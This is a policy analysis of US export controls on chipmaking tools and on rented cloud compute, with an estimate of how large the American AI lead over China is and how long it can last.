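The controls of 2023 and 2024 left four gaps. Chinese factories could buy older DUV models, especially for production they described as mature. Chinese toolmakers could buy foreign components for their own machines. ASML's engineers could maintain scanners already in China. Each new restriction came with months of notice, during which Chinese companies could place orders.

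ASML's sales show the effect of that notice. China's share of its machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts China's share of 2025 revenue at 33%, or nearly €11 billion of €32.7 billion. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and probably have over 300 running. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough to expand for three years.

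These purchases were mostly legal, so Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, could defend the enforcement of European controls in late November by saying there was "no leakage" from them. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, objected that allied rules covered too little and had let China import hundreds of DUV machines.

The stockpile also makes a ban on servicing matter more than a ban on new sales, which would not affect CXMT or YMTC for some time. Scanners need spare parts, calibration and software updates from their maker. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. FDD Action expects that an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

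### What the MATCH Act would do

A bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill in April 2026 to stop sales of the older DUV models, the supply of components to Chinese toolmakers and the servicing of installed machines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would cover every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would end the distinction between permitted and restricted models. The bill also covers the tools that cut and fill the vertical connections in stacked memory, which China needs to make its own HBM.

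The restrictions would bar listed tools from all of China, whatever the buyer intended to make. A much broader ban, on nearly any item within reach of American export law, would apply to factories that make advanced chips or belong to named companies. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, lists these companies as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. The broader ban would also cover Chinese toolmakers, denying them foreign components. Factories in China that foreign companies already own and run, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, would be exempt.

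The bill begins with diplomacy and sets a deadline:

- Within 60 days of enactment, BIS and the State Department list the tools and factories that the controls cover.
- American officials ask each supplier country to adopt matching controls, including a policy of refusing licences for servicing.
- By day 150 they either certify to Congress that every supplier country has done so, or name the countries that have not.
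- For the countries they name, they must issue rules that put those countries' tools under American control and refuse permission to service machines at the covered factories.

Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, allies would have until the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the extension. Those months would give Chinese buyers another chance to stock up. Officials who want the extension would therefore have to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

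The MATCH Act would reach foreign machines through their American content. For most goods bound for China, US export law covers a foreign product only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. The bill would lower that threshold to zero and also cover any machine that contains a chip made with American technology. A modern scanner contains many chips, and the light source in ASML's machines comes from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, so almost every tool from a Western or Japanese supplier would be covered.

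In the bill as introduced, servicing includes remote diagnostics, software updates and training as well as repairs. Negotiators have since softened this part. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban. The size of this concession depends on whether BIS presumes denial or reviews requests case by case. Because so many machines are already in China, this may be the most important change to the bill.

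### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, but neither chamber voted on it separately. Its supporters looked for a larger bill to attach it to. In July, the Senate version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, was set to include the MATCH Act and two other chip bills, according to a news report reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Sen. Banks's office. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it is very likely to become law.

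The White House opposed all three chip bills in August, Semafor reported. Resistance in Congress has since faded. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time. According to Faisal, his was the last approval the bills needed to join the defence package, after House and Senate leaders had agreed to include them. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the package.

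Part of the bill's appeal is that it would bind the executive. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* stresses that the bill would write the controls on tools into statute, as the AI Overwatch Act would for chips. Officials could still certify an ally whose controls have "the same practical effect" as the American ones, and an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with The Hague could read that phrase generously. The bill would also expire after five years.

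### What the Dutch, the EU and ASML object to

The Dutch government mainly objects to the United States making export decisions for it. It does not oppose export controls as such, but prefers to judge licences case by case. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). In June the Netherlands joined an American chip pact, and the same month its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to lobby against the bill. He told parliament in November that the country "will not be dictated to", according to *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (Pascoe, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the matter at the G20 summit in Miami in December. He argues that chipmaking tools are one of the few technologies for which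 both America and China depend on Europe, and that Europe should guard that position.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarised reporting by Politico. Sefcovic said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that the EU was already preparing for the bill to pass.

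ASML's objections are commercial, and estimates of its losses vary. JPMorgan's analysts expect revenue 10% below projections and earnings per share about 12% lower. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full servicing ban could cost 14–15% of revenue. Servicing in China is usually estimated to bring in $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, only 3–4% of ASML's revenue, so Dassen's figure presumably includes lost sales of machines that customers would not buy without maintenance. ASML already expects China's share of revenue to fall to about 20% in 2026, so part of the loss would occur without the bill. Dassen also argues that restrictions push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster.

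China could also punish firms that comply with American restrictions. In April its State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial effect, and IO+ describes decrees under which Beijing could severely punish a foreign firm for dropping a contract to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by obeying American law. Beijing might also restrict raw materials again, as it did with rare earths in 2025.

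Critics in Europe also call US policy inconsistent. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell H200s in China and takes a quarter of the proceeds, while it asks ASML to give up sales of machines that are further behind the frontier. Supporters of the MATCH Act can answer that they oppose the H200 sales too, and that the companion bills would tighten the rules on chips. But a Dutch minister has to deal with the US government as a whole, and the administration's decision on the H200 makes it harder to tell Dutch voters that ASML should give up sales for security reasons.

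### How the sponsors reply

The MATCH Act's sponsors argue for it partly on grounds of fairness. American toolmakers have been under tighter rules than their allied competitors since 2022, and if China buys from those competitors instead, the American companies lose business without any benefit to security. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents the bill as a way to make competition fairer.

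John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, answered the commercial objection by telling the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. On this view, ASML's Chinese revenue is temporary whatever Congress does, and the Netherlands would lose less from a ban than it appears to. Dassen also expects China to replace ASML's machines if it can. He and Moolenaar disagree over whether a ban would speed up that replacement more than it would slow Chinese chipmaking in the meantime.

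The bill would make Chinese factories' existing chipmaking tools harder to keep running and stop the factories from adding more, but it would not remove the tools they already have. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, overstated its effect when he said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips", as quoted in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet. Some critics doubt that the bill would have even the more limited effects, because Chinese engineers could take apart and copy the scanners that they can no longer have serviced.

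### Consent, compulsion and the cost of using it

The claim that China cannot make AI chips at scale depends on allies agreeing to restrict chipmaking tools or on the United States being able to compel them. Allied consent has worked slowly. The Dutch rules of 2023 came almost a year after the American ones and covered fewer machines, and Chinese buyers bought tools in the meantime. Yet the most valuable restriction, the ban on EUV sales to China, is a Dutch decision that several governments have kept in place over seven years.

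The US could probably force ASML to comply in the short run. The company needs American parts, and its customers include Intel, Micron and TSMC's plants in Arizona, so it could hardly defy a US rule. The Dutch government seems to expect ASML to comply. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits*, if the bill passes, the government would ask Washington not to apply the restrictions, which is more a request for an exemption than a threat to resist.

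The disadvantages would come later. American officials need Dutch help to inspect a warehouse in Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters, or to question the company's engineers. They rely on Dutch customs officers and prosecutors to catch evasion, and a government that regards a rule as illegitimate has less reason to enforce it. European suppliers would also have a motive to replace American components, which are the legal basis for the scheme. Replacing a part as complex as a light source would take many years. Because the bill's threshold is zero, a supplier that removed only some American components would still be covered, which may discourage partial efforts.

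Farrell and Newman expected the greatest danger to a chokepoint to come from allies who control hubs of their own, and ASML is the clearest example of such a hub. No European government has responded to the MATCH Act by proposing to sell EUV machines to China, and Sefcovic's offer of closer coordination suggests that the EU still wants a common policy. The more immediate risk is to future agreements. Since 2023 the Netherlands and Japan have been able to expect that adopting their own controls would spare them American ones. If Congress shows that allies who adopt controls are still given a deadline to adopt stricter ones, their governments will have less reason to act voluntarily when Washington next finds a gap, and the United States will have to compel them each time.

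## Oversight through cloud providers and data centres

Controls on chips and chipmaking tools apply to the transfer of goods, but a company that rents computing power never takes possession of a chip. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not buy Nvidia's best processors could legally use them in a data centre in Malaysia, Japan or the United States.

### Why renting was lawful

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Shipping a server to Shanghai counted as an export, but letting an engineer there send work to a server in Malaysia did not, because only the results crossed the border. In May 2025 BIS warned providers that they might need a licence if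 they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence, but Chinese customers could still rent computing capacity for ordinary commercial use.

Chinese companies used that freedom heavily. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had been training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a cloud company in Japan $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200s, a chip that no Chinese company could buy. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. TweakTown's *Loophole* relayed a report by The Information that ByteDance was also renting Nvidia chips in the United States from Oracle, the American software and cloud company.

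### What a provider can see and do

A cloud provider keeps the chips it rents out, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip it has sold. The provider, and any government with authority over it, can therefore check who the customer is by asking for ownership records and looking at how the customer pays, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The provider can also report unusually large uses, such as a big training run, which keeps thousands of connected chips busy for weeks. It can notice that pattern without reading the customer's data. If it closes the account, the customer loses the computing power at once.

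Cloud companies are therefore hubs of the kind Farrell and Newman described, through which a state can watch others or cut them off. A few firms hold most of the capacity. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that American cloud providers account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. But if Washington cuts off a Chinese developer's account, it can no longer use that account to monitor what the developer is training.

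### Earlier attempts

In January 2024, BIS proposed the fullest version of provider oversight, a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and the department could have ordered them to restrict or close accounts. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had suggested 10^26 operations as a provisional threshold for such a model. BIS did not bring the rule into force, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Michelle Nie, a visiting fellow at CNAS, has since called for cloud providers to check customers' identities, as Chip Briefing's *Weekly* noted.

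BIS also tried working through data centre owners. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let it approve trusted data centres in advance, so that they could receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Under the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, according to JD Supra, buyers in certain shipments had to certify that they would not transfer the chips, or provide cloud access to them, outside 18 listed countries and territories. For orders above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, exporters had to send BIS the certificate before shipping. The requirement had little practical effect because BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025.

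Congress has instead considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of a controlled item in the same way as its export. The House passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current bill in 2025. It has passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but was still pending in early December 2026. Industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving one country's export agency such wide authority over a service that crosses borders. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as an export when what is sold is a few hours of processing time.

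### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Trump administration acted before the Senate did. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. It controls the chips that data centres need to rent out computing power, rather than classifying the rental itself as an export.

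A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give certain companies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which the rule defines as a significant volume of computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so not asking how the chips will be used does not exempt a supplier. BIS reviews applications case by case.

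Morrison Foerster drew attention to several provisions that make the rule harder to avoid:

- Linked data centres count as one. These are sites with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole.
- The duty applies to later changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and then takes on a large Chinese one, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.
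- Putting covered American chips inside a foreign-made server does not take them outside the rule, however small their share of its value.

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat is strongest against an operator that plans to expand, because it will need new chips, and weaker against one with a full building and a seven-year tenant. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about the legal status of past rentals contestable, so operators may dispute how much the old rules already prohibited.

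The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products a user sees. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security than large AI models. The exemption matters most to Chinese companies such as ByteDance, whose main product depends on recommendations.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and Megaspeed, which American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, is based in Singapore. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the trade comes with regular reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) described these reports as monthly. A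 Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers therefore needs a licence for chips that Microsoft could bring in without one. This gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in the five countries and moves capacity towards firms that Washington can more easily compel. The American companies must still comply with the limit on serving Chinese customers.

BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face American import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system, and that it could put companies involved on the Entity List.

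The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its controls on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### What the threshold catches

Twelve million TPP is a small amount of computing power by current standards. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), an analysis of the Diffusion Rule by a research firm, equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 each. At that rate the threshold is:

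12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 servers of eight chips, which draw about one megawatt before cooling. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are 45 times that number. Japan is not one of the five countries, but the limit on serving Chinese customers applies there too.

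A developer that stayed within the limit could not train a frontier model in a useful time. A run of 10^26 operations would take 760 H100s more than four years at their peak speed, which no real training run sustains. The developer could train smaller models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processor as the H100. That run would take about five months on 760 chips.

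The limit restricts running models for users much less than it restricts training. The rule counts compute at one data centre or a linked group, so a company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without crossing the threshold at any of them. To train one model on all 7,000 chips, it would have to join the sites with fast connections, and they might then count as linked. It could serve users without those connections, because each copy of a model can run on a few servers and answer its own share of requests. Chinese companies could spread a good deal of deployment this way if enough operators accepted them as customers, though many small contracts would cost more to arrange than a large one.

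The rule also covers only chips in the controlled categories, so a Chinese company can still rent large numbers of weaker processors, such as the H20, to run its models.

### Data centres inside the United States

The largest gap is in the United States itself. The licence requirement applies only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. None of these applies to a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia, so a Chinese company can still rent it from abroad. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chinese companies may also still legally build their own data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

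The exclusion has some justification. A data centre in Virginia is within reach of American inspectors and courts, and smuggling its chips to China would be harder than smuggling them from a warehouse in Southeast Asia. The government could also order an American provider to cut off a customer much faster than it could persuade a foreign one. But a model trained in Virginia is as useful to its Chinese owner as one trained in Malaysia, and the owner can download the finished model. If the aim is to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, the exclusion undermines it. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap because it would apply to the use of a chip wherever the chip was.

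### How much Chinese companies were renting

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much capacity Chinese customers rented before the rule, and King found no sign that the companies share any total they keep with the public or the US government. King therefore calculated bounds. The upper bound is about 9 million H100-equivalents. King started with the roughly 16 million that remain after excluding sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, then subtracted about 5 million reserved by frontier laboratories in the United States and other capacity that was not for rent. The lower bound, 670,000, comes from press reports of particular Chinese rentals.

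The upper figure is a ceiling, since it would require Chinese companies to have rented every commercially available chip in the world. King thought the real number was probably close to 670,000 if the reports were accurate. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk simulated many combinations of plausible inputs and estimated about 1 million, which would raise China's access to compute by at least 80%. Both estimates exceed what Huawei's main AI chip probably added in 2025.

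The lower bound depends on which deals journalists discovered. Tencent's Japanese contract amounts to about 34,000 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of the total, so a handful of unreported contracts of that size would raise the total noticeably. An independent check is to estimate how much computing power Chinese models need and subtract what Chinese companies own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the need at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but its author admitted to a good deal of guesswork, and an error in either figure would make the difference wrong by the same amount.

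Even on the low estimate, renting was one of China's main sources of advanced computing power, and earlier limits on sales did not affect a large part of its supply. The November rule could therefore have a larger immediate effect than any recent change to the thresholds for buying chips.

### The first two weeks

Suppliers reacted before the 90 days ended. Nanos and colleagues, citing the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, reported on 4 December that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Supermicro, two large server makers, had reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

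These are second-hand reports, and the rule is not the only possible cause. The Megaspeed affair had already made Southeast Asian business look risky to Nvidia and its lenders. A halt in shipments may end once BIS begins to issue licences, but the banks' reaction may last longer. A data centre usually borrows against its future rent, and a lender cannot rely on a seven-year contract if the tenant might need a licence that BIS could refuse. No one has yet measured whether Chinese companies are using less rented compute.

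### Whether providers know their customers

All of this assumes that someone in the chain can tell who is using the chips. In guidance on its scheme for trusted data centres, BIS acknowledged that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the servers, manage their digital security and use the computing power. The landlord may know only the company that leases the hall. That company may rent to a reseller, and only the reseller may know the final user. The rule covers indirect access and requires checks on ownership and control, but each company relies on what the next one tells it.

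A Chinese developer could rent chips through a local partner or a newly formed company with no visible Chinese parent. Customers can hide their identity more easily than their use of the chips. A firm with three employees that rents 5,000 B200s for a year should attract questions, so identity checks work best on the very large contracts that matter most for training. They work less well on many small contracts, which are also the most likely to fall under the threshold.

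The exemption for recommender systems makes compliance harder for providers, because whether a contract needs a licence can depend on what the customer computes, and a provider does not normally look inside a customer's programs. The same chips can train a recommender or a language model, and a customer might switch from one to the other after signing. An operator could look for clues such as how heavily the chips are used and how much data passes between them. BIS has given operators an incentive to look, but a customer may also have an incentive to disguise its work, and the exemption gives it a plausible explanation.

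Oversight also depends on foreign governments. American officials need Malaysia's permission to enter a data centre in Johor and compare its tenants with its records. The threat of import restrictions may secure Malaysia's formal cooperation without giving its officials much reason to inspect closely.

### Whether Chinese developers still want American chips

A cloud provider can monitor or cut off only the customers that use its chips. Chinese demand for rented chips is strong for now because Chinese AI companies are still short of compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, a report from visits to several of them, cited an estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Renting chips abroad, in Malaysia for example, has also let these companies avoid Chinese customs, which has held up imports of H200s.

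Chinese demand for Nvidia's processors could weaken. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, reported that Chinese-made chips had begun to run popular models and were starting to be used for training. Developers who adapt their software to Huawei's processors have less reason to return to Nvidia's when access reopens.

Some analysts preferred to let Chinese developers keep training on rented foreign clouds, because Washington could have learned from providers what the developers were doing and could have cut them off in a crisis. The counterargument is that Washington was not collecting that information, since BIS had never enforced an identification rule, and that the models trained in the meantime were real gains for China. Chinese developers also knew that the access could end, so they had reason to use it as much as possible while it lasted.

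Under case-by-case licensing, BIS could compromise by approving some contracts on condition that the provider reports large training runs, which would recover part of the 2024 proposal. If it refuses nearly all contracts, Chinese developers will turn to domestic chips, smuggled chips, contracts below the threshold and data centres in the United States. Of these, only the American data centres would let US officials see much of what the developers were doing.

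## Strategies that depend on staying ahead

Controls on chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power give the United States more compute than China. Several American strategies assume that this extra compute will keep American AI models ahead of Chinese ones, and they include plans for using the time gained.

### Who wants a lead

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped an older American policy. The United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies, which let it sell them older products. Sullivan said this was no longer enough for advanced chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The controls followed this logic. Their thresholds stay fixed while American chips improve, so the gap between what Nvidia can make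 and what it can freely sell to China widens each year unless officials make exceptions, as they did for the H200.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for keeping a lead in AI models in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research around 2027 and then to improve very quickly. He thought a country that reached that point a year or two before its rivals might gain a military advantage as lopsided as the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991. He also wanted the lead for safety, because a country comfortably ahead could spend an extra six months making its systems safe at the most dangerous point, while one only two months ahead could not.

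In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposed a coalition of democracies. Its members would secure their chip supply, scale up quickly and deny chips and chipmaking tools to adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer its benefits to countries that supported them. Amodei thought even a temporary advantage might become a lasting one, because rivals would eventually decide they had more to gain by joining than by competing.

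The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put more weight on markets and aimed to promote exports of American AI technology. Feith summarised its defensive half as denying advanced compute to adversaries, tightening controls on chipmaking tools and their subsystems, and pressing allies not to fill the gaps. The plan also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, to test Chinese models and publish the results, so the government now measures the lead it is trying to keep.

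In 2026 Amodei began to argue for using some of the lead for safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that AI was advancing much faster than before because it was helping to build its own successors, and that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would, among other things, make a developer wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

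Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, set a lead of 12 to 24 months as the goal and estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead.

### Four uses that compete with each other

A military lead matters only if armed forces can use a new capability before the other side has it. Anthropic expects governments to deploy some capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, within weeks. Defenders can also gain from a short lead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding such flaws, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

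Bargaining power depends on what the other side believes it will lose by refusing a deal. Anthropic argues that AI safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, disagrees in part, arguing that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that slows both sides. A large lead may therefore give China a reason to talk but make it less willing to accept a freeze at current positions.

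Market dominance depends less on having the best model, because many customers will take a slightly weaker one if it is cheap and they can run it on their own computers. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are a few months behind but still take much of the world market because they cost less.

Slowing down for safety work is the only use of the lead that shortens it. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the months used for safety are no longer available for bargaining or military advantage. A strategy that relies on one lead for all these purposes therefore counts the same months more than once.

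### How compute is meant to become a lead

Developers have improved AI models largely by training them with more compute. They also need compute to test which training methods work and to run the finished models for users. A country with more chips can therefore train larger models, test more ideas and earn more revenue to buy more chips.

A simple calculation turns a compute advantage into time. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows g-fold a year, and the follower always has 1/R as much as the leader. The follower matches the leader's present level after T years, when its own growth has made up the ratio:

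g^T = R, so T = ln R / ln g

If the leader has ten times the compute (R = 10) and training compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4), then T is 2.30 / 1.39, or about 1.7 years. Training compute grew at about that rate in the early 2020s.

Because the formula is logarithmic, large changes in R have modest effects. At g = 4, doubling the leader's advantage R, whether from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100, adds six months to the lead. Smuggling or renting that doubled China's compute would shorten the lead by six months.

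R is uncertain. Epoch AI's import records imply an R of about 7, which gives a lead of 17 months. Anthropic cites an estimate of about 11 under tighter US controls, which gives 21 months.

### What the tests show

Measured gaps are much shorter than that. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the fullest official comparison, put the best Chinese model CAISI had tested about eight months behind the American frontier.

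CAISI's statistical model gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI estimated abilities for 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five equally weighted fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then looked for when an American model had reached the same ability as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The match was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

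On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own figures showed a gap of only about two months. Most of the difference from CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and a test cannot separate models that all score near the maximum. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw any results, which is a good reason to trust its figure over DeepSeek's. But CAISI is not neutral either,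 since NIST describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

Other measurements mostly fall in the same range. On Epoch AI's index of combined benchmark scores, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and judged it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 (NIST, 2026). The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had put open models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

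Some published figures express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had shrunk to 6% in June 2026, from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. When tests are close to their ceiling, a small difference in score can still mean a gap of many months.

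Kimi K3 shows how much the American lead can vary by field. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in July 2026, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described it as a possible rival to the best American systems. A week later, American and British government testers found it much weaker at hacking. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported a score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The testers used a single benchmark with 41 tasks, as NIST acknowledged, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

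The latest reports suggest the gap may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

### Why the lead is shorter than the formula predicts

The formula includes only compute, but models also improve because researchers find better training methods. Many of these methods spread quickly through published papers, staff who change jobs and models with public weights.

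Adding shared methods to the formula removes much of the discrepancy. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor *a* each year, and the follower learns them as soon as the leader does. The follower's effective compute then grows by a factor of *g* × *a* each year, and the lead becomes ln *R* / ln(*g* × *a*). Researchers estimate that *a* was about 3 for language models up to 2023, so *g* × *a* is about 12.

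| Leader's compute advantage (R) | Lead from compute alone | Lead if methods are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 11 months |
| 7 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 7 months |

The right-hand column is close to the measured gaps. Chinese companies also had access to more compute than they imported. If renting abroad added about 80% to what they could use, R would fall from 7 to about 4. The close match does not prove that shared methods explain the gaps, because other combinations of causes would produce the same number of months.

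The formula also shows how demanding Anthropic's goal is. If methods are shared, a 12-month lead needs 12 times the compute and a 24-month lead needs 144 times. No current estimate of the American compute advantage is near 144 times, so a two-year lead would also require American companies to keep their methods from spreading.

Distillation passes on more than published methods do. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can then avoid much of the cost of the experiments and data that made the stronger model's answers good. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saved labs from building their own data pipelines. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser,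 accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic sells models that compete with Moonshot's, so it has a commercial interest in the accusation. Kimi K3's results are at least consistent with it. American companies limit the hacking help their models give, so a model that copied them would have few good examples of hacking to learn from and would do worse at it than at ordinary coding. The same results could equally come from Moonshot putting less effort into hacking, or training its model to do well on popular tests.

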